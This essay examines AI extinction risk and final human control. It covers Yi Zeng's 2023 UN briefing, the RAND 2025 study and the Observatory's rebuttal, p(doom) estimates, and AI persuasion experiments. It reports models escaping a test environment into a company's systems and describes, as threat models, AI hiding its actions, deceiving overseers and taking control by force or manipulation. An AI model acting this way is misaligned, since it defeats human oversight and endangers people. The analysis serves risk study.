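# AI that replaces human decisions, the risk of human extinction, and the case for final human control

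## The 2023 warning to the UN Security Council, and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks people normally do by thinking, such as translating a text, reading an X-ray or planning a route. As AI has improved, people have begun to let it make decisions as well as calculations, and researchers, companies and governments disagree about how far this should go. Some argue that people must always make the final decision, because giving up that control could lead to human extinction. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, made this argument to the United Nations Security Council on 18 July 2023, at the Council's first debate on AI.

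Zeng spoke as a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* also lists him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a member of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, and an adviser on AI ethics to UNESCO and the World Health Organization. The other two people who briefed the Council that morning were António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic.

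### What Zeng said

Zeng's briefing takes up less than two pages of the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). He gave it as a personal view, and much of it was about uses of AI he wanted more of, such as protecting biodiversity, spotting disinformation and defending computer networks. In the second half, he warned that all current AI, including generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images), consists of tools that "seem intelligent but have no real understanding", so people could not trust them as responsible agents. He said AI should not make life-and-death decisions or conduct negotiations between states, where it might exploit and amplify human failings such as deception and distrust. He also objected to chatbots writing "I think", since in his view there is no "I" in the model. People should let generative AI assist them, he said, but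 "never trust it to replace human decision-making".

Zeng told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction, "simply because we have not yet found a way to protect ourselves" against AI that exploits human weaknesses. On the long-term risk, he added that nobody has given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding a solution might take decades. He also asked that humans always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons. Guterres urged the same principle at that meeting and again in a later UN debate, which Caixin Global's *Humanity's Fate Can't Be Entrusted to Algorithms* (2025) describes.

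### Support, delegation and final control

Zeng's contrast between assisting people and replacing them matches the distinction between decision support and delegation. In decision support, the AI informs or recommends and a person decides. In delegation, the AI's output takes effect without a person deciding each case.

Military writers make a finer distinction, based on the person's relation to the "loop" in which a machine senses, decides and acts. In an air-defence battery with a human in the loop, the computer proposes a target and waits for an officer to approve it. With a human on the loop, the battery fires by itself, but an officer watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the battery fires by itself and nobody can intervene. Only the first arrangement is decision support; the other two are delegation, because the battery fires without waiting for approval.

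Final control is people's power to approve, refuse or reverse a decision, and to take back the authority to make it. It does not require a person to approve each case. A city can let software time its traffic lights for years and still have final control, so long as officials can overrule the software and go back to the old system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a long analysis of how AI disasters might unfold, takes the same view of whole societies. It uses "meaningful human agency" to mean that people can in practice challenge decisions, change the goals and revise the rules, even if they don't supervise every action or understand every component.

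It is not entirely clear which of these Zeng was asking for. On nuclear weapons, he wanted a person to make the decision itself. Elsewhere, "replace human decision-making" could mean any delegation, or only delegation that people cannot take back. He also said that AI cannot be trusted as a responsible agent "to help humans make decisions", which taken literally would rule out decision support too, yet a few sentences later he recommended AI as an assistant. The same tension appears in remarks he made in Beijing in July 2026, which the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). He called AI a tool that should assist people, but told his audience never to use it to help them decide. The charitable reading is that AI may supply information while a person does the judging, though the two are hard to separate when the information is a recommendation.

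### Superintelligence, loss of control and extinction

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Zeng gives a stricter definition in an interview published in English as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). He expects a superintelligence to be something like a living being, with its own consciousness and many thoughts that humans could not follow. The usual definition does not include consciousness, and the danger does not seem to depend on it.

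Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems and have no clear way to regain that power. An incident in July 2026 fell short of this. 招, 刘 and 孔 (2026), in *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”*, reported OpenAI's admission that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Containment failed, but full loss of control would mean that OpenAI had no clear way of stopping the models afterwards. Zeng said in July 2026 that the moment for losing control arrives when people want to give up their own responsibility, which could happen without any machine escaping.

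Speakers on this subject often run several bad outcomes together. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three of them:

- Extinction means that no living human being remains. A disaster that killed billions and left survivors would not qualify.
- Irreversible collapse means that people survive but permanently lose the capacity to keep up or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- Permanent disempowerment means that people lose meaningful influence over where their civilisation is going, along with any realistic way of getting it back. They might remain numerous and well off.

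These outcomes can overlap, and none automatically leads to another. In 2023 Zeng used the word "extinction", the hardest of the three to bring about. But his rule about decisions applies most directly to disempowerment, which could result from a long series of carelessly delegated decisions without anyone dying.

### The argument in steps

Zeng gave a speech, and he did not lay out a proof. Put in order, his reasoning runs roughly like this:

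1. Current AI has no real understanding, so people cannot trust it as a responsible agent.
2. AI can exploit human weaknesses, and nobody has found a way to protect people from this.
3. Nobody has given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind.
4. AI therefore carries a risk of human extinction, both in the near term and in the long term.
5. People should therefore keep final decisions for themselves and let AI only assist.

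In the speech, Zeng gave the rule about decisions before he mentioned extinction, so the link between the last two lines is a reconstruction. It also requires assuming, as Zeng did not state, that the risk is lower when people keep a decision than when they hand it over.

Zeng wrote more about the near term in an article published six weeks earlier, in June 2023. He wrote that present-day AI makes kinds of mistakes that people cannot predict. If one of its operations threatened human survival, the system would not recognise this, because it does not understand what humans are or what life and death mean, and people might not notice in time. AI could also feed existing hostility, prejudice and misunderstanding between people. Networks would spread the effects around the world, autonomous weapons would make them lethal, and malicious users might set off this process deliberately. Zeng considered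 all this more urgent than superintelligence because it does not require AI as capable as a human being.

The near-term case therefore contains two mechanisms, blind error and manipulation, which call for different remedies. A person who checks the machine's output might catch an error, but that person can also be manipulated.

### Whether AI still lacks understanding

The first premise, that AI lacks understanding, has held up least well. Clark, who briefed the Council alongside Zeng, wrote in *Import AI 480* in late 2026 about a startup called Physical Superintelligence, which had used AI to prove a quantum conjecture. He said it was quickly becoming normal for computers to extend human knowledge. If understanding means being able to apply ideas correctly to problems nobody has solved before, then AI has it, at least in mathematics, and the premise is out of date.

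Zeng may mean something else by real understanding. In 2023 he complained that AI would "not even know what we mean by humans, death and life", so perhaps he means a grasp that only a creature with something to lose can have. No theorem can settle whether a machine has that. But then it is hard to see why trust should depend on it, rather than on how reliably a system behaves and what it is aiming at. Some people who understand death commit murder. Pilots rely for hours at a time on an autopilot that understands nothing in this sense, because engineers have tested its behaviour within known limits.

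The premise also uses the word "responsible". A responsible agent can answer for a decision, explain it honestly and take the blame, and it is doubtful that any current AI can do this well enough to satisfy a court or a bereaved family. This part of the premise does not weaken as the systems become smarter, but it supports only the conclusion that some person must answer for every decision. That is narrower than Zeng's conclusion, because a commander or a hospital director can answer for decisions they did not personally make.

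Zeng's doubts now seem to be more about AI's values than its comprehension. At a Beijing forum in July 2026, as 招 and colleagues reported, he said that the behaviour of large models reflects the statistics of internet text and that the models have not formed human values of their own. Doubts about values are much easier to defend, because a system can prove theorems and still have no settled concern for anyone.

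The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls the same worry misalignment. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people responsible for it intend. The World Economic Forum (2026) reported Bengio's explanation that AI systems learn at first by imitating humans and, like humans, have a strong survival instinct. A system that understood exactly what people wanted but pursued a different goal would be more dangerous than one that misunderstood them.

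Even if the premise about understanding were entirely false, three grounds for final human control would remain. Developers cannot yet be sure what goals their systems are pursuing. People can be manipulated, whether or not the manipulator understands what it is doing. The systems also remain unpredictable. Clark told the Council in 2023 that developing them was like "building engines without understanding the science of combustion". Zeng's long-term argument cannot rely on AI's lack of understanding, because a superintelligence as he defines it would understand more than people do.

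### From missing protection to extinction

Zeng's "simply because" leaves out a step. The lack of a known remedy for a danger does not show how bad the danger can get. Nobody has a vaccine against the common cold, for example, and it does not threaten the species. The argument also has to explain how manipulation could lead to the death of every human being.

Sienicki and Sienicki divide such a catastrophe into stages: a hazardous process begins, it has serious effects in the world, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, the damage reaches the scale of a civilisation, and finally survival or recovery fails. Zeng's own example of automated diplomacy would have to pass through all of these stages to end in extinction. Suppose two nuclear powers let AI systems negotiate for them, and the systems inflame distrust on both sides. The talks would have to end in war rather than just a bad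 treaty, and mediators, generals and heads of government would all have to fail to stop it. The destruction would have to cause societies far from the fighting to collapse. The remaining people would then have to die too, on every continent and on remote islands, including those who depend very little on modern infrastructure. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one stage does not establish the next, and that an argument for extinction needs a further mechanism that would reach all the survivors.

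They also put the point as a formula. Write *p* for the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and *Q* for the probability that humanity, once in the catastrophe, avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The probability of reaching one of those endings by way of a catastrophe is then

*p* × (1 − *Q*)

To use made-up numbers, if the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the chance of then avoiding the worst outcome is 99%, the chance of reaching that outcome through catastrophe is 0.1%. The total also needs a second term for endings that involve no catastrophe, such as a slow slide into disempowerment. The missing protection Zeng describes raises *p* but gives no information about *Q*, which accounts for most of the difficulty in an argument about extinction.

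Zeng claimed only that there is a risk, and a person could accept that while thinking the risk tiny. Others reject even that much for the near future. *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (陈, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said in September 2026 that the chance of the world ending in 2030 was 0%. It also reports that Bengio, who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, asked people to distinguish what scientists know about the risks from what they can only reasonably infer, where experts still disagree. Zeng's argument contains some of each. Experiments have shown that AI can change people's minds, but it is a long inference from that to AI being able to do so with fatal results for everyone.

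The premise about human weakness also creates a problem for Zeng's own conclusion. If AI can exploit people's distrust, prejudice or fatigue, it can do so as an adviser. A minister who signs whatever the system recommends has little more than formal authority. Zeng partly recognised this. He asked for human control of weapons that was "adequate, effective and responsible", and gave the example that designers must avoid overloading the person in charge with information. A rule that a human must decide would leave the manipulation in place if it didn't address the state that human is in.

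### A superintelligence with no reason to care

Zeng's premise is that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to protect humans. He did not claim that it would hate them or want to harm them. In a June 2023 article, he wrote that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants, and that many people expect it to compete with humans for resources.

The comparison with ants also supports an objection to the argument, since few people have a practical reason to protect ants, yet ants are doing well. Indifference becomes deadly only when the stronger party wants something the weaker one needs, such as land or energy, and ignores the damage. The argument therefore depends on a conflict over resources as well as a lack of concern, and on a superintelligence strong enough to win.

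Zeng has also used ants to make a different point. In a lecture at Peking University, which the Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* describes, he said that when he asked a generative AI model about ants, its answers were generally about how people can use them, for instance as medicine, jam or animal feed. The model had learned from people to treat other things as resources. Machines that learn from human conduct may also learn how the strong treat the weak. This helps to explain an odd passage in the 2023 speech, where he said that people might need to change how they treat one another and other species before they could solve the problem of superintelligence.

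This premise also does not fully support the rule about decisions. If a superintelligence existed and did not care about people, a rule reserving final decisions for humans would help only as far as humans could enforce it against a system much better than they are at planning and persuasion. The premise is a stronger reason not to build such a system until somebody has solved the problem than to keep a person in the loop afterwards. Zeng's later statements lean towards not building it until then.

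Zeng thought in 2023 that finding a reason for superintelligence to protect people might take decades. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said in June 2026 that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to the interview summary by Reed (2026). If both are right, superintelligence could arrive long before that reason is found.

### Small risks over a long time

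Someone who finds Zeng's chain of events far-fetched may still have reason to worry, because a small risk that never goes away adds up. Let *p* now stand for the chance of extinction in any one year. The chance of getting through that year is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *n* years in a row is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of extinction at some point during the *n* years is

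1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Nobody has measured *p* for AI. The values below only show how the formula behaves.

| Risk in each year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |

A constant extinction risk of one in a thousand per year adds up to nearly one in ten over a century. At 1% a year, extinction becomes more likely than not within 69 years.

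Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the group AI Safety Connect, told the Chinese outlet The Paper that aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear technology accept risks far below 1%, in some cases as low as 0.001% (澎湃新闻, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, 2026). He contrasted this with a figure of 20% for AI, which he attributed to founders of the field such as Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. He gave no time period for any of these numbers, so they are hard to compare directly. A total risk of 20% spread evenly over a century is about 0.22% a year.

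The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year's outcome is independent of the others. Neither assumption is likely to hold for AI. Rising capabilities could push *p* up, while growing safety efforts could push it down. If the risk began at 1% a year and halved every ten years, the total over a century would be about 18% instead of 63%, and it would hardly grow after that. This is why the words "not yet found" matter so much in Zeng's speech. The total risk levels off if people steadily learn to contain the danger, even if it starts out high, but otherwise keeps growing for as long as they are exposed to it.

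### Zeng's position since 2023

By February 2026 Zeng was distinguishing more sharply between the near and the distant future. In an interview conducted for the *People's Daily* and later carried by China Daily, he said developers can deal effectively with typical problems such as privacy leaks and disinformation. They do this by repeating a cycle of attack, defence and evaluation, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, developers fix the problems found, and they then measure the result. This view is much more hopeful than his 2023 statement that no protection existed.

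Zeng was more pessimistic about superintelligence. The usual way to give a model human values is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. He thinks this will probably fail for a superintelligence. His definition suggests why, since people cannot sensibly reward thoughts and actions they cannot follow. He also warned that even a slight mismatch between a superintelligence's goals and human values could grow into a catastrophe because the system would be so capable. His remedy is for the AI to develop empathy and moral intuition from within, and in the meantime he would rather go slowly.

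Other researchers partly support him. Yang, Yan and Wang, in *Misalignments and RL Failure Modes in the Early Stage of Superintelligence*, find that deceptive and misaligned behaviour becomes harder to detect in advance as models grow stronger and act more independently. Their overview covers current models, so it shows a trend but not where it ends. According to Reed, Irving thinks the companies' plans for aligning superintelligence might work but lack compelling evidence. That is a different forecast from "will probably fail", but either would be a poor basis for handing over decisions that nobody can take back.

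In July 2026 Zeng returned to the language of 2023. 观察者网 reported him as saying that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed, because people had found no short-term way to stop it exploiting their weaknesses. He added that nobody would ever build a completely safe AI. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the February interview, but the difference may be that the problems he called manageable were leaks and disinformation, not manipulation. A count he presented later in July may also help explain it. His team had catalogued 176 types of harmful human behaviour and had so far seen fewer than 30 of them in large models. A cycle of attack and defence repairs only the flaws that attackers think of trying. The right prompt may bring out the other types, as Zeng fears, or current models may not have them, and the count alone is not enough to determine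 which.

His most recent statement is also the most optimistic. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, when he held a chair at Renmin University of China, he said research had shown that a model could become highly safe without any real loss of problem-solving ability. The interview, 光明网's *乌镇声音｜曾毅：“安全这件事，鱼与熊掌可以兼得”* (2026), takes its title from his remark that in safety one can have both the fish and the bear's paw, which reverses a proverb from the Chinese philosopher Mencius that a person must choose between them. He wanted governments to warn companies of hazards as a public service, and countries to tell one another about serious incidents so that the same accident would not recur elsewhere. This is consistent with what he said in July, because a highly safe model is still not completely safe. It does affect the arithmetic, because shared warnings are one way a yearly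 risk could fall.

Zeng's views only partly match those of official China. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found in September that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Two months later, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, but unlike Zeng, it did not call for slowing down. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that some may read the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

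## Could AI kill everyone? The RAND study of 2025

Zeng told the Security Council that AI carried a risk of extinction, but he did not describe how everyone would die. In May 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report that tries to work this out. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, led the study and wrote it with his colleagues Lathrop and Moon.

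The team began as sceptics. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seemed more real to him than AI doom. The team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for an AI to kill them all with any tools it might have. A single convincing scenario would disprove the hypothesis, so they looked for one.

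The RAND study examined what an AI would have to do to kill every human through nuclear war, disease or climate change, three dangers that people often regard as threats to the species. It did not examine whether an AI would want to do this. A collapse of civilisation, or a war that killed billions but left survivors, did not count as extinction.

The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a scenario that might or might not kill everyone does not contradict it. Three scenarios cannot prove it either, since an AI might use some other means. The findings about each danger are therefore more informative than the verdict on the hypothesis.

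### Nuclear war, disease and warming

RAND found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer considers a case in which an AI launches all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland on Earth. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, though this is only mildly reassuring because nobody knows how much ash it would take to kill everyone. Vermeer expects that such a disaster would probably still leave survivors who could rebuild.

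Disease worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's about 8.2 billion people would leave roughly 820,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The disease would have to kill 99.9999% of humanity to leave only about 8,000 survivors.

This arithmetic assumes that the disease reaches everybody. Some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening, so the AI would have to find and kill them in some other way. On the other hand, the 820,000 survivors would be scattered. A city of a million would have about a hundred of them, with nobody to run the water supply or the hospitals. The RAND team warned, in a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), that a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so extinction might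 follow even if enough people had survived the first one. The team could neither determine whether a pandemic started by AI was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

RAND judged that speeding up ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and the team found that enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. They called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They kept the hypothesis only because they could not see what AI would contribute. People could do the same thing without AI, and an AI would have to organise production on an industrial scale while hiding it from international monitors.

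Vermeer stresses that none of these extinction scenarios could happen by accident, which counts against Zeng's worry about extinction through blind error. According to RAND's findings, a mistake could kill an enormous number of people, but hunting down the communities that had gone into hiding would have to be deliberate.

### Four requirements, and what delegation would supply

From the three scenarios, the team drew up a list of what an AI would need. They concluded that it would fail unless it had all four of these things:

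- an objective of causing human extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough to succeed;
- the ability to carry on without people, because it would have to keep acting after societies had begun to collapse.

Delegating decisions to AI would most directly give it control of physical systems. The RAND team considered three ways AI might cause a nuclear war. In one, a government deliberately puts AI into its chain of nuclear decisions, so the AI would have access without breaking in. A company that lets software run a chemical plant also gives it control, on a smaller scale. AI could also get control without being given it. The OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 did so without permission.

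Delegation would reduce how much persuading and hiding an AI had to do, though it would not make the AI more persuasive. If a manager has to approve every unusual order at a chemical plant, the AI must deceive the manager each time, but if the orders go out automatically, it only has to avoid setting off an alarm.

To keep operating without people, an AI would need machines that do physical work. A power company might let AI decide which turbines to run, but people would still replace the worn parts. The RAND team judged that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Before an AI could operate without people, capable robots would have to take over repair, mining and manufacturing, which is a much bigger change than handing decisions to AI.

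The objective would have to come from somewhere else, either a malicious person or training that went wrong. RAND may also have set this requirement too high. An AI could make the planet uninhabitable while pursuing some other goal, and accept human deaths as a side effect. Sienicki and Sienicki's central claim is similar, that catastrophic AI risk does not require an explicit intention to harm humanity. But an indifferent AI would have little reason to track down a few thousand people on remote islands unless they were in its way. RAND's requirement seems right for disease, where somebody has to go after the survivors, but doubtful for warming, which would reach them by itself.

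A rule that people keep final control would therefore make it harder for an AI to command physical systems and to act undetected, but would not change its objective. If RAND is right that all four requirements are necessary, reliably blocking one of them would be enough to prevent extinction by AI. That would be difficult, because the rule would have to hold in every country and against systems that might take control without permission. Vermeer thinks it plausible that somebody could create an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps without intending to.

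### The reply: control first, extinction later

A month after the report came out, the Existential Risk Observatory published a reply called *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three methods. Its main objection was that RAND had asked how an AI could kill everyone directly, rather than how it could take control first. It argued that conquerors seldom kill all the people they want to rule, and instead show enough strength to make further resistance look pointless.

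The Observatory's example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, about 0.01%, and led it to surrender. The Observatory argued that an AI could similarly take control of humanity by force, or by manipulating people's beliefs and hiring them to do its work. Once in control, it could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan". In a discussion below the article, a defender of this argument added that an AI in control could order some people to kill others and would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

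The reply seriously weakens RAND's list of requirements. In RAND's scenarios, an AI has to finish killing everyone while the power stations are failing. An AI that already ruled the world would not face that time pressure. It could make people build the robots that would later replace them, and it would no longer need to hide. Of the four requirements, only the objective would remain a serious obstacle.

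The Observatory says less about that objective. It writes that an AI in control could cause extinction "if desired", and much of the argument depends on that condition. An AI fighting for control would have a reason to kill the people who resisted it, but that reason would weaken once it had won and they were no longer a threat. Extinction would then require another motive, such as a need for the land and energy that people use, or the wishes of a murderous person directing the AI. The Observatory argues that once AI is capable of taking control, the danger exists whatever its builders intended, because the motive could come from misalignment or from a bad actor. That is a good reason to worry about who or what gains control. But once a single system was in charge, only its motives would matter, and they might not include extinction.

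The Rotterdam figures also make the assumption about resistance look stronger than it is. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion, with German troops already deep inside the country, so the conquest took more than a bombing that killed 1,150 people. The Dutch also surrendered because they expected to live. People who knew their conqueror meant to kill them all would have nothing to gain by giving up. Even after the surrender, the Dutch government carried on the war from London, and the Allies freed the country in 1945.

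An AI might avoid some of these problems by promising to treat people well, and if it controlled every country, there would be no Allies to rescue them. But it would then have to hide its intentions from all of humanity, and taking control was supposed to make that deception unnecessary. The Observatory has shown that taking control could be much easier than killing everyone, which is strong support for the danger of disempowerment but weaker support for the danger of extinction.

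### Who has to prove what

Sienicki and Sienicki's chain of events, which runs from a harmful process through failed intervention to failed recovery, helps to locate the disagreement. For a single path to extinction, the chance of the whole chain is

*a* × *b* × *c*

Here *a* is the chance that AI starts a process that does enormous harm, *b* is the chance that people then fail to stop it, and *c* is the chance that nobody survives if they fail. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 10% and *b* is 50%. If *c* is 1%, the chance of extinction by this path is 0.05%. If *c* is 50%, the chance is 2.5%, which is fifty times as high.

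RAND concentrated on *c*, while the Observatory concentrated on *b*. Even after supposing that an AI had launched every warhead on Earth, RAND still asked how the last survivors would die. It assumes that humanity survives unless those who believe in extinction can explain that step. The Observatory thinks that *c* is no longer small if people fail to stop an AI from taking control, so sceptics have to explain why anyone would be safe under its rule.

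RAND's standard could require evidence that nobody can get until it is too late. The Observatory's standard could make the claim impossible to refute, because a believer can answer that a superintelligence would find a way round any obstacle a sceptic points out. The Observatory admits that calculation would do little to prove or disprove its scenario, and calls this "inherently frustrating".

The burden of proof ought to fall on both RAND and the Observatory. Sienicki and Sienicki want evidence for every stage, and they point out that we learn little about overall risk from blocking one path until somebody has examined the others. RAND therefore still has to address the means it did not study. Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that a claim of permanent loss of control needs separate evidence, since people who lose control for a time may get it back. The Observatory assumes that people would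 not regain control.

They add that avoiding extinction during a fixed period is different from avoiding it for ever. RAND mostly studied a single campaign of destruction, while the Observatory allowed an AI unlimited time. Both could be right, RAND about the next few decades and the Observatory about what could happen after a permanent loss of control.

### The warnings of September 2026

Neither side gave a probability of extinction. Several people who build AI did in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that he believed the company was trying its best but did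 "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior employees were generally more worried. Hubinger was talking about future systems. He considered the current risk low, according to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026).

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board the same week. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he said he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" if that happened. He also saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) pointed out that Christiano had long expected AI to develop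 fairly gradually and be made safe, which makes his alarm more striking.

Christiano, unlike Hubinger, gave no percentage and made the loss of control conditional on how people build superintelligence. He also said that most people could die, which would leave some survivors. Like the Observatory, he described the deaths as following the loss of control.

Other well-known people have estimated "p(doom)", insiders' term for the probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) observed that some of these estimates refer to literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The table compares several of them with the results of two organised forecasting efforts.

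| Source of the estimate | Probability | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "doom" |
| AI experts in a 2022 tournament (median) | 3% | AI causes extinction by 2100 |
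| Expert forecasters in the same tournament (median) | 0.38% | AI causes extinction by 2100 |
| AI forecasting programs, 2026 | under 5% | AI kills about a billion people by 2050 |

Some of these estimates contradict one another even allowing for their different definitions. If AI killed everyone within a decade, it would also have killed a billion people by 2050, so the first cannot be more likely than the second. Hubinger's figure for the first is more than 10% and the programs' figure for the second is less than 5%, so at least one of them is wrong. Spread evenly over the years, Hubinger's estimate is also about two hundred times the expert forecasters' median.

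### What the numbers can and cannot establish

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against using such figures. They found no adequate basis for a probability. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but AI has never caused an extinction. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact from thousands of small ones, because they understand how size and frequency are related. No comparable theory exists for AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

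A forecaster could exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career without anyone being able to tell from the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the honest forecaster would score better.

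The 2022 tournament supports some of their pessimism. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money as an incentive, but few changed their minds. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the figures are too high because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to join the field. That is possible, but people who expect a disaster may also refuse to work on AI, which would make the figures too low. If the probabilities are as unreliable as they believe, low estimates are no more trustworthy than high ones.

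Hinton has said much the same about his own estimates, telling CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Gold (2026), an engineer responding to Hubinger in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that the public hears 10% from a senior researcher and assumes it is based on evidence. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, agreed that most listeners understand it this way. Among people who often put numbers on their beliefs, a 20% chance that AI kills everyone means something closer to "unlikely but far from impossible".

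Understood in that way, Hubinger's number is good evidence that a person with inside knowledge of Anthropic's models considers extinction a serious possibility and is willing to embarrass his employer by saying so. Cynics suspected the company of advertising the power of its products, but his admission that it has no plan would be unlikely to reassure customers. The number does not show that one in ten futures ends in extinction, or which of the paths RAND studied leads there.

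In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport rejected the forecast. He thinks the abilities of large language models are too limited and uneven for agents built on them to become superintelligent or threaten the species on their own. The mathematical results of late 2026 make the claim about limits harder to defend, although proving theorems is not the same as running an economy without people. Although Newport doubts that such agents will cause extinction, he considers some of them dangerous because companies equip them with hacking tools and leave them to work for days without supervision. He wants companies to stop developing these agents.

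*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) described a more promising way to forecast. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, AI programs predict disasters of many sizes, beginning with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can check the forecasts of smaller disasters and might learn something about larger ones from the results, much as they can learn about large asteroids from small ones. But the relationship between small and large AI disasters could change as the systems become more capable, so years of minor accidents might be little guide to a system that was able to take control.

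Even a rough probability can matter to a decision. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, does not know how worried to be, but he points out that cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected eight million lives. Vermeer accepts that extinction is possible but opposes shutting AI development down because people care a great deal about its benefits. That argument is incomplete, since people can want the benefits without accepting a 10% chance of dying for them, and a pause would only delay the benefits. How long a delay is worthwhile depends on the probability of extinction, which nobody can measure. Vermeer's other proposals depend on it much less. He wants fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics, all of which would protect people from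 one another as well as from AI.

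## Experiments on AI persuasion, and on protecting people from it

Researchers can test Zeng's claim that people have no protection against AI that exploits their weaknesses. The results also bear on RAND's list of four things an AI would need in order to kill everyone, since persuasion is one of them. In most of the experiments, participants rate how far they agree with a statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI model instructed to change their minds, and then rate the statement again. Researchers usually compare them with a control group whose conversation was about something else.

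### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, received pay for about eight hours of preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

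The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion on British policy questions, over and above the change in the control group.

| Persuader | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
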